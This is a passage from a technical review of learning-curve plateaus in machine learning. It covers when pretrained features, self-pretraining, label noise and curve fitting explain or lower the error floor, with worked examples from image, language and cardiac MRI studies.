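| Fine-tuned: 0.05 + 0.8·n^(−0.5) | 0.130 | 0.058 | 0.051 |

At 100 labels, the frozen and fine-tuned models have the same error. Past about 280 labels, the frozen model does worse than a model trained from scratch.

If even the best classifier on the frozen features makes avoidable mistakes, no number of labels will prevent them, so test error has a floor. An additive bound doesn't prove that a real curve levels off, because it is only an upper limit on the error.

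More unlabelled data may not prevent a plateau either. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (2020) analyses self-supervised learning in which a model predicts one part of the input from another. It bounds the squared error by σ²·d/n plus two terms that do not depend on n, where σ² is the noise in the labels, d is the number of features and n is the number of labelled examples. One of the constant terms comes from learning the pretraining task imperfectly, and more unlabelled data can reduce it. The other measures how far the data depart from the assumption that the two parts of the input are unrelated once the label is known. This departure depends on the task and the pretraining method, so it would remain even with unlimited labelled and unlabelled data.

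Ge and colleagues give an extreme case in which the inputs are random noise with the same spread in every direction, and the useful features are some unknown combination of those inputs. The unlabelled data look the same whichever combination is right, so they cannot help identify it. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the pretraining to be informative, meaning that a model that closely matches the distribution of the unlabelled data must also come close to the right features, up to differences that do not matter for the task.

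*Toward a Unified Statistical Theory of Multi-View Pretraining* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that predict missing facts in databases. Its bound has separate terms for the labels and for pretraining, and more labels cannot fix a lasting mismatch in the features. A more flexible classifier on top may not help. In one analysis that the survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes, such a classifier can fit the target better, but it also amplifies errors in the frozen features and needs more labels.

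### Four sources of error in frozen features

Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, measured how much each limitation contributes. They split the test error of a linear classifier on frozen features into four parts, each equal to the amount the error would fall if one limitation were removed. Pretraining a new encoder (the network that produces the features) for every step of this decomposition would have taken too much compute, so they kept one encoder, pretrained on the ImageNet training set, and changed the images used to train and test the classifier.

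| Part of the error | Cause | How they estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder generalisation | Too few unlabelled images | Error on test images, minus error on training images held back from the classifier |
| Probe generalisation | Too few labels | Error on the held-back images, minus the classifier's error on its own training images |
| Representation usability | Features that a linear classifier cannot use well | The classifier's training error, minus that of a supervised network of the same design |
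| Approximation | A network too limited for the task | Training error of the supervised network |

Only the probe generalisation error shrinks as labels accumulate, so it corresponds to the reducible error, B·n^(−β). E is roughly the sum of the other three errors. Dubois and colleagues assume a Bayes error of zero in their main analysis, since no design choice affects it.

They applied this to 169 pretrained networks covering 28 self-supervised objectives and seven years of research. Poor usability was once the largest part of the error, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, mostly because of contrastive methods, which learn to match altered views of the same image. Probe generalisation error has been the largest part since SimCLR. Encoder generalisation error was small throughout, and approximation error was negligible.

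If those estimates are right, the best frozen features had not reached their plateau even with all 1.3 million ImageNet labels. However, the method probably overstates how much error more labels would remove. It uses the classifier's training error as an estimate of its error with unlimited labels, but a classifier can fit accidents of its training set, which would make this estimate too low. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, for example, the classifier has about two million weights, more than the number of images.

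Usability and probe generalisation also tend to trade off, which makes learning curves cross. A wide network pretrained with SwAV reached 76% accuracy with all the labels but only 37% with three per class. A vision transformer (which treats an image as a sequence of patches) pretrained with MSN reached 74% with all the labels and 63% with three per class. In the learning-curve formula, the SwAV network had a lower E and a larger B.

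The number of features has a similar effect even within one network. When Dubois and colleagues took 384 features instead of 1,536 from the same pretrained transformer, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 57.9% with three labels per class, but fell from 77.3% to 77.0% with all the labels. A laboratory that chooses features using a handful of labels may therefore pick ones whose error levels off at a higher value.

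The estimates apply only when the images that train the classifier also belong to the pretraining set, so they do not cover features learned from one kind of image and used on another. Dubois and colleagues pretrained only 14 of the networks themselves, so the sample depends on which networks other researchers chose to publish.

### How much frozen features lose

The shortfall varies a great deal between tasks. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021) pretrained the same kind of network with SimCLR on a million unlabelled images from each of several collections, then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features with all of that collection's labels.

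| Target task | Accuracy with frozen features | Accuracy from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 50.1% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 64.4% | 74.1% |
| iNat21 (10,000 species of plants and animals) | 49.3% | 79.1% |

A network trained from scratch did far better on the same iNat21 images, so the task cannot explain the 30-point gap. A newer method, BYOL, still left a gap of about 25 points. Cole and colleagues suggest that contrastive pretraining keeps the broad features that separate dogs from cars but neglects the fine ones that separate similar birds. Fine-tuning the whole network with plentiful labels brought accuracy close to that of training from scratch, as expected if freezing the pretrained network caused the loss.

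A pretrained network contains some information in a form that a linear classifier can't use. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hid 75% of the patches in each image and trained a transformer to reconstruct the missing pixels. A linear classifier trained on the frozen features of a large network of this kind classified 73.5% of ImageNet images correctly. Retraining only the last of the network's 24 blocks of layers raised that to 81.0%, and retraining all 24 gave 84.9%.

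Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) give a later and more extreme example in *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners*. They trained a transformer to predict an internal description of each image patch from the patches before it. Fine-tuning gave 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet, but a linear classifier on the frozen features reached at most 14.1%. They explain that the network's output stays close to the raw description of each patch, so the linear test captures little of what the layers in between have learned. The plateau with frozen features can therefore be a poor predictor of the plateau after fine-tuning.

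Recent contrastive methods do better but are still less accurate than supervised training when they use only ImageNet images. *ViTAMINS* (2026) applies such methods to artificially difficult comparisons. Its best frozen features from a base-size transformer reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a supervised network of the same size.

But freezing does not always lower accuracy, and sufficiently good frozen features can beat training from scratch with more than a million labels. The highest score in the collection that Dubois and colleagues assembled was 85.0%, from frozen features of CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with their captions. He, Chen and colleagues got 82.6% from a large transformer trained from scratch on ImageNet. The CLIP result is not purely self-supervised, because captions are a form of human description.

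### Gains that persist with every label in use

He, Chen and colleagues compared three sizes of transformer. Masked autoencoders kept an advantage when fine-tuned with every ImageNet label. The pretraining used the same images as the labelled task, without their labels, so the gain did not come from extra images.

| Network | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy after pretraining | Multiplier if E = 0 |
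|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 82.3% | 83.6% | 1.3 |
| Large | 82.6% | 85.9% | 2.0 |
| Huge | 83.1% | 86.9% | 2.3 |

These gains do not show that pretraining lowers E, because error can still be falling when the labels run out. The last column shows how many times more labels would bring the same improvement if E were zero and error fell with the exponent of 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues found for ImageNet. These figures are rough, because the networks differ and the multipliers would be larger if E were above zero. Still, doubling the labels could plausibly have given the large network most of the improvement it got from pretraining.

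The pattern across sizes also suggests reducible error. Moving from the base network to the huge one gained less than a point with training from scratch and more than three with pretraining. He, Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to overfitting in the larger networks. They also note that supervised pretraining on 300 million labelled images had similarly helped larger networks most. If many more labels have the same effect, the networks trained from scratch were probably short of data and had not reached their floor.

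Newer self-supervised methods have raised the base network's score only slightly. *Learning Mask Invariant Mutual Information for Masked Image Modeling* (2025) reports 84.1% after fine-tuning, half a point above the masked autoencoder of 2021. With equal lengths of pretraining, its method outperformed the masked autoencoder by 2.8 points with 1% of the labels and by 0.6 points with all of them. The choice of pretraining method thus mattered less with more labels, but because both models were pretrained, the comparison does not show how much either improves on training from scratch.

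The scores from Xu and colleagues, 83.8% for a base network and 85.3% for a large one, also have no matching run from scratch. They are 1.5 and 2.7 points above the from-scratch scores of He, Chen and colleagues. But the newer networks divide the image into smaller patches and include several later improvements to the transformer, which together raised accuracy from 78.2% to 81.3% in a shorter test. Without a from-scratch run of the same design, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from pretraining.

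*Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* compared two networks that differed only in their starting weights, with the same design, data augmentation and training settings. The pretrained network trained stably, while training from scratch failed, so pretraining affected optimisation and not just overfitting. However, the shared settings may have been unfair to the network with random weights, which may need smaller weight updates early in training. Its failed run gives no estimate of the error that a well-tuned run would approach.

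### Self-pretraining on the labelled task's own data

Better evidence for a lower E comes from networks that cannot fit their labelled examples. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) studied self-pretraining, in which a transformer first learns to fill in hidden parts of the labelled task's own inputs and then trains on the labels. This adds no outside data. They repeated an earlier experiment by Amos, Berant and Gupta on five tasks from the Long-Range Arena, a benchmark of long sequences.

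| Task | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy after self-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ListOps (nested operations on lists of numbers) | 40% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 images, read pixel by pixel | 50% | 72% |
| PathFinder (whether a line connects two points) | 67% | 85% |
| Retrieval (comparing documents) | 78% | 88% |
| Text classification | 65% | 89% |

Less overfitting cannot explain the whole improvement, because accuracy on the training examples also rose substantially in the two tasks where the researchers examined it most closely. This happened even in single-layer networks. Pretraining on data from a different task in the benchmark also helped somewhat, so part of the benefit did not come from learning about the task's own inputs.

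Coser and colleagues traced much of the benefit of pretraining to attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position in a sequence draws on every other position. In one-layer networks on CIFAR-10, training from scratch gave 48.6% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 60.7% when only the weights that determine these amounts started from their pretrained values, about the same as when all the weights did. It was 50.2% when all the weights except those started from their pretrained values.

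They also froze attention at its random starting values and trained the rest of a deeper network from labels. Accuracy did not change on three of the five tasks and rose by three points on CIFAR-10, so training the attention weights from labels had given almost no benefit on those four tasks. On PathFinder, the fifth task, accuracy fell to 50%, the rate for guessing.

A short calculation shows how labels can fail in this way. At the start of training, attention is nearly uniform, so every position draws about equally on all the others. The network then averages its outputs over all positions to predict the label. Suppose attention shifts slightly towards neighbouring positions, but each position still receives the same total attention. The outputs at individual positions change, but to a first approximation their average doesn't. The label loss therefore has zero slope in that direction,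 so training on labels doesn't push attention towards neighbours. Pretraining predicts a hidden value from the output at that value's position, so its loss can have a nonzero slope in the same direction.

The proof covers only the very start of training in a simplified network whose attention does not depend on the input. It describes one possible obstacle to training from labels but does not show that such training can never get past it. In the trained networks, though, self-pretraining did produce attention concentrated on nearby positions, the kind of pattern the proof concerns.

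None of these experiments varied the number of labels, so they did not measure E directly. The argument for a lower E is based on training error. More examples usually make a training set harder to fit, so a model that already makes many mistakes on its training examples is unlikely to reach a low test error just by training on more examples. Self-pretraining reduced the training error, so it probably lowered E for these networks and this training recipe.

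A better training recipe might lower the plateau without any pretraining. Building a preference for nearby positions into the network raised from-scratch accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.1% to as much as 59.6%, almost half of the gain from self-pretraining. On PathFinder, none of the alternatives got above 68%. The self-pretrained networks also trained for longer, making 200 passes through the data before the 100 passes with labels that both groups made. On CIFAR-10 and ListOps, ten pretraining passes were enough for a large gain, so extra computation is unlikely to explain it. PathFinder needed about 100, so extra computation is a more plausible explanation there.

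This result differs from that of Newell and Deng, who concluded that pretraining mainly reduced overfitting. Their convolutional networks have a built-in preference for nearby pixels, while a transformer that reads pixels one by one has to learn it. Pretraining may lower E only where labels alone cannot teach the network something it needs.

### Saturation as pretraining improves

A different plateau appears when the number of labels stays fixed and pretraining improves. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, collected more than 4,800 experiments with image networks of ten million to ten billion parameters. All the pretraining was supervised, on either JFT (303 million labelled images) or ImageNet21K (14 million). For each network, they compared accuracy on the pretraining task with accuracy on more than 20 target tasks, mostly using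 frozen features and between 1 and 25 labelled images per class.

As pretraining accuracy rose, target accuracy rose more and more slowly and often levelled off well below 100%. With u for the error on the pretraining task, they fitted

target error = k·u^a + F

F is the target error that would remain if the network made no mistakes on the pretraining task. On some tasks, such as classifying land use in aerial photographs, the error had already levelled off within the range of the experiments. For others, F is an extrapolation.

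Abnar and colleagues argue that F is not simply the Bayes error of the target task. The Bayes error depends only on the task, but F changed with the pretraining collection and fell as the number of labels per class increased. F must therefore have been above the Bayes error in at least some of those settings. It isn't clear from this argument how far above it was, or whether the lowest values of F were close to the Bayes error.

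F also differs from E because the horizontal axis is the quality of pretraining, not the number of labels. It is closer to the transfer gap that Mikami and colleagues measured, which also shrinks as labels are added. Most of the experiments used at most 25 labels per class, so much of F could have been error that more labels would remove.

Even so, the likely cause is the same one that raises the plateau for frozen features. For tasks that levelled off early, features from the middle of the network worked at least as well as those from the last layer. On images of colorectal tissue, the best features came from around the fifth or sixth layer. Abnar and colleagues conclude that the later layers had specialised in the pretraining task and lacked the fine detail that the target task needed. In some cases, changing how the final layer was trained made the network worse at the pretraining task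 but better at the target task.

Cole and colleagues found a similar limit with self-supervised pretraining when they varied the number of unlabelled images. Cutting the images from a million to 500,000 lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and cutting them to 250,000 lowered it by two to four. Going from 250,000 to 50,000 often lowered it by more than ten. Dubois and colleagues measured a small encoder generalisation error, which also suggests that, at the size of ImageNet, more unlabelled images of the same kind would do little to lower the error floor.

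In those experiments, larger image sets also meant longer pretraining, so the effect of new images can't be separated from that of extra computation. In *On Pretraining Data Diversity for Self-Supervised Learning*, Hammoud, Das and colleagues (2024) had every network process 50 million images in total, with more repeats for smaller sets. They pretrained and tested on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, using frozen features. With SimCLR, accuracy rose from 36.9% with 10,000 distinct images to 48.8% with 50,000, but only to 49.8% with 100,000. With Barlow Twins, another method for matching altered views, the last doubling still added 3.6 points, so the point where gains level off depends on the method as well as the data.

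The kind of image mattered more than the number. Hammoud and colleagues found that, with equal computation, large and varied collections could not outperform smaller ones closer to the target task. Cole and colleagues had found the same on iNat21, where frozen features reached 49.3% accuracy after pretraining on a million of its own images and 37.3% after pretraining on a million from ImageNet. Pooling collections brought no significant improvement. When frozen features have levelled off, collecting pretraining images closer to the target or unfreezing the network is therefore more likely to help than collecting more images of the same kind.

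## What a plateau can consist of

With frozen features, test error levels off because the features lack something the task needs, and unfreezing the network lowers the plateau. The cause of most plateaus is less obvious. It may be noise in the task, in which case further spending on models or labels is wasted. Or it may be a limit of the model, the training recipe or the way the data is collected, in which case changing the right one would reduce the error.

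For many plateaus, E is probably the Bayes error plus some avoidable error. When the error measure is cross-entropy, an exact identity separates the two parts.

### The entropy identity

Let P(y|x) be the true probability of answer y given input x, and Q(y|x) the probability that the model assigns to it. The model's cross-entropy is the average of −log Q(y|x) over inputs and their answers. Since −log Q equals −log P + log(P/Q), averaging gives

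cross-entropy = H(Y|X) + KL(P‖Q)

H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy, the average of −log P(y|x). It measures how uncertain the answer remains to someone who knows the input and all the true probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over inputs. It measures the extra penalty for using the model's probabilities Q instead of the true probabilities P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q matches P.

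The model appears only in the KL term. In principle, a larger network, better training or more labels can shrink that term to zero, but they cannot change H(Y|X), which depends only on the task.

Take the earlier example of blurred handwriting, in which one digit in ten could equally be a 1 or a 7. Suppose a model gives every blurred digit a 90% chance of being a 1 and a 10% chance of being a 7, and gives the right answer a probability of 98% on clear digits. With logarithms to base 2, the penalties in bits are:

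| Digits | Entropy | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred (10%) | 1.000 | 0.737 | 1.737 |
| Clear (90%) | 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Average over all digits | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

If this model's learning curve had levelled off at 0.2 bits, half of the plateau would be noise and half would be the model's overconfidence. Yet its error rate is already at the Bayes error, the lowest possible, because it labels every blurred digit a 1 and gets half of them wrong, which is 5% of all digits. A plateau that is half avoidable when measured in bits can therefore be pure noise when measured by error rate.

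Experimenters can measure only the sum in this identity, not the size of each part, because nobody knows the true probabilities for a real task. A perfect model on a task with 0.2 bits of entropy would level off at the same height.

### What a theorem on language models assumes

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves that no model, trained on any amount of data, can have a loss below this floor, H(Y|X). The proof needs almost no assumptions, since it follows from KL divergence never being negative. A related theorem shows that a model can resolve at most a fraction I(X;Y)/H(Y) of the uncertainty in the answer, where I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the information that the input carries about the answer. This limit holds because the model sees only the input, and processing an input cannot add information about the answer.

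The other result is that the loss approaches H(Y|X) as model size and training data both grow without limit. The theory behind it assumes much more. It divides the dependencies between words in the training text into components and assumes that their strengths follow a power law, as does their usefulness for prediction. It also assumes that a network learns each component from data as kernel ridge regression would (a well-understood method for fitting smooth functions), and that the number of parameters sets a budget for how many components the network can represent. Under these assumptions,

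error(N, n) = max(A·N^(−α), B·n^(−β)) + H(Y|X)

apart from smaller terms, where N is the number of parameters and n the number of training tokens. With a model of fixed size, more data eventually leaves only the parameter term, so

E = H(Y|X) + A·N^(−α)

Even in this theory, any actual model plateaus above the entropy. The formula also has no term for training that fails to find a good solution, or for new data that repeats old data. It gives the lowest possible plateau, but no reason to think that an observed plateau is that low.

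Majumdar also looks for such floors in published benchmark scores. On most writing benchmarks, the best models had nearly equal scores well below the maximum, while the top scores were near perfect on every mathematics benchmark where the leaders tied. This fits the idea that good writing is partly a matter of taste, which no input can settle. But the measure of saturation uses only how close the top five scores are, and models built by similar methods could also tie because of a shared limit.

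The floor also depends on what counts as a right answer. Many programs can meet the same specification, so the exact text of a program has positive entropy even when its specification is complete. If a program counts as right when it passes a test suite, that entropy need not cause any errors.

### Changes that would lower a plateau

Noise is the only cause of a plateau that no change to the model can remove. For each of the other causes, a specific change should lower the error.

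| Cause | Change that should lower the plateau |
|---|---|
| Noise in the answers | None, with the same inputs and the same definition of a right answer |
| Too few parameters | A larger model with the same examples |
| Optimisation that stops short | Longer training, better settings or different starting weights for the same model |
| Information missing from the inputs | Extra or sharper measurements for the same examples |
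| New examples that repeat old ones | Examples from new sources, with the same total number |

If changing the model lowers the plateau, the plateau was not all noise. A change that makes no difference is weaker evidence, because a larger network may be harder to train or may need more varied data before its size helps. The tests can also overlap, because a larger network sometimes fits its training data more easily. An improvement therefore does not necessarily mean that the smaller network lacked the capacity.

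**Too few parameters.** The fixed-size speech models of Hestness and colleagues are the clearest case, since larger models kept improving with the same recordings.

**Optimisation that stops short.** Tuning a model can remove a plateau that looked final. In *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines*, Partin, Brettin and colleagues (2020) predicted, without pretraining, how strongly cultured cancer cells respond to drugs. One of their models was a set of decision trees with the software's default settings. On NCI-60, the largest data set, its mean absolute error levelled off at 0.0554 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the fitted curve, doubling the 675,000 training examples would reduce that error by only 0.01%. With tuned settings, the same kind of model reached 0.0326 on the same data, which is 41% lower.

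Partin and colleagues describe the plateau of a learning curve as the irreducible error, reached when a model has exhausted its learning capacity. That error is irreducible only for a given model with given settings. Tuning the settings could have changed both the size of the trees and how the software fitted them, so the comparison shows that the plateau was not all noise, but not how much of it came from capacity and how much from training. For neural networks, the self-pretraining experiments of Coser and colleagues separate the two more cleanly, because only the starting weights needed to change.

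**Missing information.** For fixed inputs, missing information has exactly the same effect as noise, but further inputs can supply it. Majumdar shows that an extra input C lowers the entropy floor by I(C;Y|X), the information that C adds about the answer beyond what X already gives. If the other digits in a postcode settled half of the blurred cases in the example above, the entropy would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 bits and the Bayes error from 5% to 2.5%. Adding those digits defines a new task with a lower Bayes error, which is often what a practitioner wants. More context could close the gap when a medical diagnosis rests on too few tests, whereas preferences about style may have no settled answer.

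Poor inputs can affect the slope as well. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) found in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that adding random noise to the photographs in CIFAR-10 markedly changed the exponent β. Merging the classes of a related dataset, CIFAR-100, into broader ones had no visible effect on β.

**Repeated examples.** The formula for a learning curve assumes that every example adds something new, which fails when many examples come from one patient, one speaker or one laboratory. A standard result about averages gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose n measurements come equally from g sources, and two measurements from the same source have correlation ρ. For estimating an average, they are worth

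n / (1 + (n/g − 1)·ρ)

independent measurements. As n grows, this approaches g/ρ and goes no higher. With 100 sources and ρ = 0.5, no number of measurements is worth more than 200 independent ones.

Suppose the same rule held for a model whose error would otherwise be n^(−0.5), with no floor. Its error would be 0.100 with one example from each source and 0.073 with 19 from each, and it would level off at 0.071. With 1,900 examples from 1,900 sources, the error would be 0.023. These numbers are only an illustration, because a network does more than estimate an average, but they show how a plateau can come entirely from how people collected the data.

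The drug data might have this problem. Partin and colleagues took 750,000 responses from NCI-60, which covered 47,541 drugs but only 59 kinds of cell. The learning curve of their best neural network was beginning to level off, and the predicted gain from doubling the data was 5%. On a smaller data set with 812 kinds of cell, the predicted gain was 15%. The two sets differ in size and in other ways, and the researchers left the effect of repeated cells and drugs for later work. Measuring new kinds of cell would test this explanation better than testing more drugs on the same 59.

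### How a fixed model approaches its floor

Bahri and colleagues show that a plateau can appear without noise. In their simplest setting, a student model learns to reproduce answers that a teacher model generates exactly. Both predict with a weighted sum of features, but the student has only some of the teacher's features, so its error stays above zero even with unlimited examples. The Bayes error is zero, so all of the remaining error comes from the student's limited size. This error falls roughly as a power law as the student gets more features.

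They call the approach to such a floor variance-limited. If the number of examples is much larger than the number of parameters P, then

error(n, P) = E(P) + c/n

where c is a constant, so β = 1. A finite training set gives a slightly wrong picture of the whole population of examples, and this pushes the trained weights away from the values they would have with unlimited data. The pushes go in random directions and largely cancel on average. What remains is proportional to their variance, which shrinks as 1/n. The argument requires the trained weights to change smoothly with the data, and Bahri and colleagues expect it to hold for training on random batches but did not prove that. In experiments with networks of about 1,000 parameters and far more examples, they measured exponents very close to 1 for several image collections, network designs and loss functions.

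A large network with relatively few training examples can fit all of them, and its error depends on how well it interpolates between them. If the inputs vary in d independent ways, the typical distance to the nearest training example shrinks as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. Bahri and colleagues call this resolution-limited learning. The learning curve's exponent should be proportional to 1/d, and they expect about 4/d for networks that fit smooth functions in nearly straight pieces. With d = 16, the exponent would be 0.25, and ten times as much data would remove 44% of the reducible error, compared with 90% in the variance-limited case.

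Teacher networks with two to nine inputs gave exponents close to 4/d. The relationship was less clear for real photographs, where d is an estimate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies at least three competing explanations for this kind of scaling.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) finds that the linear models it analyses can be in both regimes at once. The scarce resource, whether data or parameters, has the slow exponent that depends on the task, while the plentiful one has an exponent of 1. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) likewise describes variance-limited scaling as the scaling that occurs when researchers increase a resource that is not the bottleneck. In Majumdar's formula, the bottleneck is the larger of the two terms inside the maximum, and the c/n correction is among the smaller terms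 that the formula omits.

So when a model has far more examples than parameters, its test error will soon settle at E(P), and more labels will do little to reduce it. But an exponent near 1 isn't enough to tell what E(P) consists of, because a fixed model's error approaches its floor in the same way whether the floor comes from noise, too few parameters or both. Only comparing models of different sizes can separate these causes.

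The gain from a larger model early in training is a poor guide to how far its plateau will move. As a network gets wider, its loss approaches that of an infinitely wide one, and theory predicts a gap proportional to 1/width. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* reports that this rule holds early in training, but that after long training the gap follows a different power of width, which depends on the task.

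### A learning curve for cardiac MRI

All of these explanations could apply to a curve in *Self-Supervised Pretraining for 2D Medical Image Segmentation* (Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth, 2022). The network received one slice of a heart MRI scan and had to classify each pixel as left ventricle, right ventricle, heart muscle or background. The scans came from 100 patients in the Automated Cardiac Diagnosis Challenge (ACDC) dataset. Of about 25,000 slices, 1,900 had labels, all from two moments in the heartbeat.

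They used a U-Net throughout, which compresses an image with an encoder and then produces a labelled map of it with a decoder. They pretrained the encoder with supervised learning on ImageNet, BYOL on ImageNet, BYOL on all the cardiac slices, or either kind of ImageNet pretraining followed by BYOL on the cardiac slices. BYOL is a self-supervised method that trains a network to predict, from one altered view of an image, the output of a slowly updated copy of the network for another view. They then trained the whole U-Net on labelled sets ranging from one slice to the full training set, with ten random seeds for each size. They measured error with the Jaccard loss, which is 1 minus the ratio of the overlap between the predicted and true regions to their combined area.

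Supervised ImageNet pretraining did best with few labels. Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth had expected better results from the two-stage pipelines, which pretrain on ImageNet and then on cardiac slices, but both kinds of pretraining on ImageNet alone gave lower errors. With BYOL in both stages, the network converged in about 200 steps, four to five times faster than with the other pipelines, but it did not need fewer labels.

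With ImageNet pretraining, the error seemed to follow a power law up to about 30 slices, or 2% of the training set. Above 75 slices, it fell noticeably more slowly. Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth interpreted the bend between 30 and 75 slices as the transition to irreducible error and concluded that so few slices are enough to get close to the minimal error, though they also note that more slices still improved the results. The bend is good evidence that additional labels helped less for this network and this collection of scans, but much weaker evidence that the remaining error is irreducible.

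Part of that error was clearly avoidable for at least one pipeline. When all the labels were used, supervised ImageNet pretraining followed by BYOL on cardiac slices gave significantly worse overlap than any other pipeline. The patients, labels and network design were the same, so label noise cannot account for the difference. This comparison does not show how close the best pipeline came to the limit set by label noise.

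A different network might also have done better. On ACDC's *Leaderboard* (2022), the top two methods reached a Dice score of 0.928 for the left ventricle at greatest contraction, and the third reached 0.912. The Dice score is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is perfect agreement. The top two methods therefore closed 18% of the third method's gap to a perfect score. Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth used a small decoder to make the encoder matter more. Training a larger decoder on the same labels would test whether that choice raised the error at which the curve levels off.

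The training schedule could have made the bend look sharper than it was. Every run had the same number of steps, equal to 150 passes through the full training set. A run on 30 slices therefore went through them about 7,500 times. If the repetition caused overfitting, it would have raised the error at the left end of the curve and made the early fall steeper. Choosing the number of steps for each training-set size would show whether this mattered.

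Repeated patients are, I think, a more serious alternative.

 The researchers drew slices at random from all the patients, so the first few slices mostly came from different people, and later ones increasingly came from people already in the training set. If about 1,500 training slices were spread evenly over the 100 patients, the expected numbers would be:

| Labelled slices | Patients represented | Chance that the next slice adds a new patient |
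|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 | 75% |
| 75 | 54 | 49% |
| 300 | 96 | 4% |

New patients therefore start to run out at around the point where the curve bends. This could be a coincidence, and two slices from one patient may still show different levels of the heart or different moments in the heartbeat. A simple experiment would compare two sets of 80 slices, one with a single slice from each of 80 patients and the other with 16 slices from each of five. If the 80-patient set gave a much lower error, scans of new patients would probably lower the plateau too.

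Having the same patients in the training and test data could also distort the measured error. *MedSeg-7D*, a collection of medical images with fixed training and test sets, warns that dividing ACDC by slice causes this overlap. Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth do not report whether they kept the patients separate. If they did not, the error on new patients could be higher than the curve suggests.

Some of the remaining error in the ACDC curve is very likely noise, and the best argument for this is that annotators disagree. The edge of a heart chamber is often unclear, and *Towards automatic classification of cardiovascular magnetic resonance Task Force Criteria* notes that annotators differ most in the slices at the top and bottom of the heart. For another collection of scans, *Cardiac digital twins at scale from MRI* cites average Dice scores between experts of 0.93 for the left ventricle and 0.88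 for both the heart muscle and the right ventricle.

A model that learns from one expert can pick up that person's habits and agree with them more closely than a second expert does. In *Cardiac function in a large animal model of myocardial infarction*, two observers' segmentations of the heart muscle agreed with a Dice score of 0.82, while the model agreed with one of the observers at 0.84. When that observer repeated the work, the two attempts agreed at 0.90, so the model still had room to improve. The floor for such a model is therefore not always the disagreement between experts, and the relevant noise is closer to the one expert's own inconsistency.

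## Whether a fitted curve can show where the plateau lies

Comparing a plateau with the noise in the labels requires knowing how high the plateau is. Experiments rarely reach it, so researchers usually fit error(n) = E + B·n^(−β) to the errors measured at the sizes they have tested and take E as the plateau's height. Such a fit can pass close to every point and still give a badly wrong E, because B and β can change to compensate.

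### Why errors in one constant hide in the others

Suppose the true learning curve is 0.05 + 2·n^(−0.5), with a floor of 5%. With 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 labelled examples, the errors are 11.3%, 8.2% and 6.6%. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.196 and no floor passes through the first and last points and gives 8.6% for the middle one, about half a point too high. With a test set of 2,000 examples, the standard error of a measured error rate near 8.2% is 0.6 points, so we could not use these measurements to tell the two curves apart. At 1.6 million examples, though, the true curve gives an error of 5.2% and the pure power law gives 2.7%.

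Other floors work about as well. For each assumed E, the table shows the curve that passes through the two outer points.

| Assumed E | β | B | Error at 4,000 | Error at 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.196 | 0.44 | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| 3% | 0.304 | 0.68 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 5% (true) | 0.500 | 2.00 | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| 6% | 0.799 | 13.3 | 7.8% | 6.0% |

A higher floor accounts for more of the error at every n, and its share is larger at large n. Subtracting 5 points removes 44% of the error at 1,000 examples but 76% at 16,000. The remaining, reducible error falls faster, so β has to be larger. B grows thirtyfold down the table because it is the reducible error extrapolated back to a single example. Barnett's values of E, fitted to at most 1,100 tokens of text, are subject to the same trade-off with β and B.

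More test examples would help, but if each model had its own random test sample, ruling out the no-floor curve at two standard errors would take about 21,000 examples per sample, and ruling out a floor of 3% would take about 55,000. Testing all the models on the same examples reduces these numbers somewhat, because models tend to fail on the same hard cases.

Widening the range of training sizes helps more. If the outer sizes are 1,000 and 256,000, a pure power law through the errors at those sizes misses the true error at 16,000 by 1.2 points, and about 2,600 test examples are enough to rule out the power law. All these figures exclude variation between training runs, which makes the problem harder.

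### Error at N and data-reliance

Hoiem and colleagues faced this trade-off with image classifiers. For a fixed β, the formula is a straight line when plotted against n^(−β), so weighted least squares gives E and B. They repeated this fit for 99 values of β between 0.01 and 0.99 and kept the best, with a small penalty for values far from 0.5. Apart from an adjustment for noise, the weights gave each training size the same total influence, however many models were trained at that size. They modelled the noise as a constant part, from random initialisation and optimisation, plus a part proportional to 1/n, from the random choice of training examples.

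The fitted curves seemed to predict error well. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained 16 models with 25 images per class, eight with 50, four with 100, two with 200 and one with 400. They then left out one training-set size at a time and predicted the error at that size from a curve fitted to the others. Across 16 kinds of classifier, the predictions were typically off by 1.04 percentage points, compared with 1.21 when the fit was unweighted.

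A simulation tested how precisely a fitted curve can estimate E, the asymptotic error. For a network trained from scratch on photographs of scenes, it drew one measurement at each of four training-set sizes, using the observed averages and spreads, and fitted a curve to them. Over 100 repeats, the predicted errors near the tested sizes were stable, but the estimate of E "varies widely".

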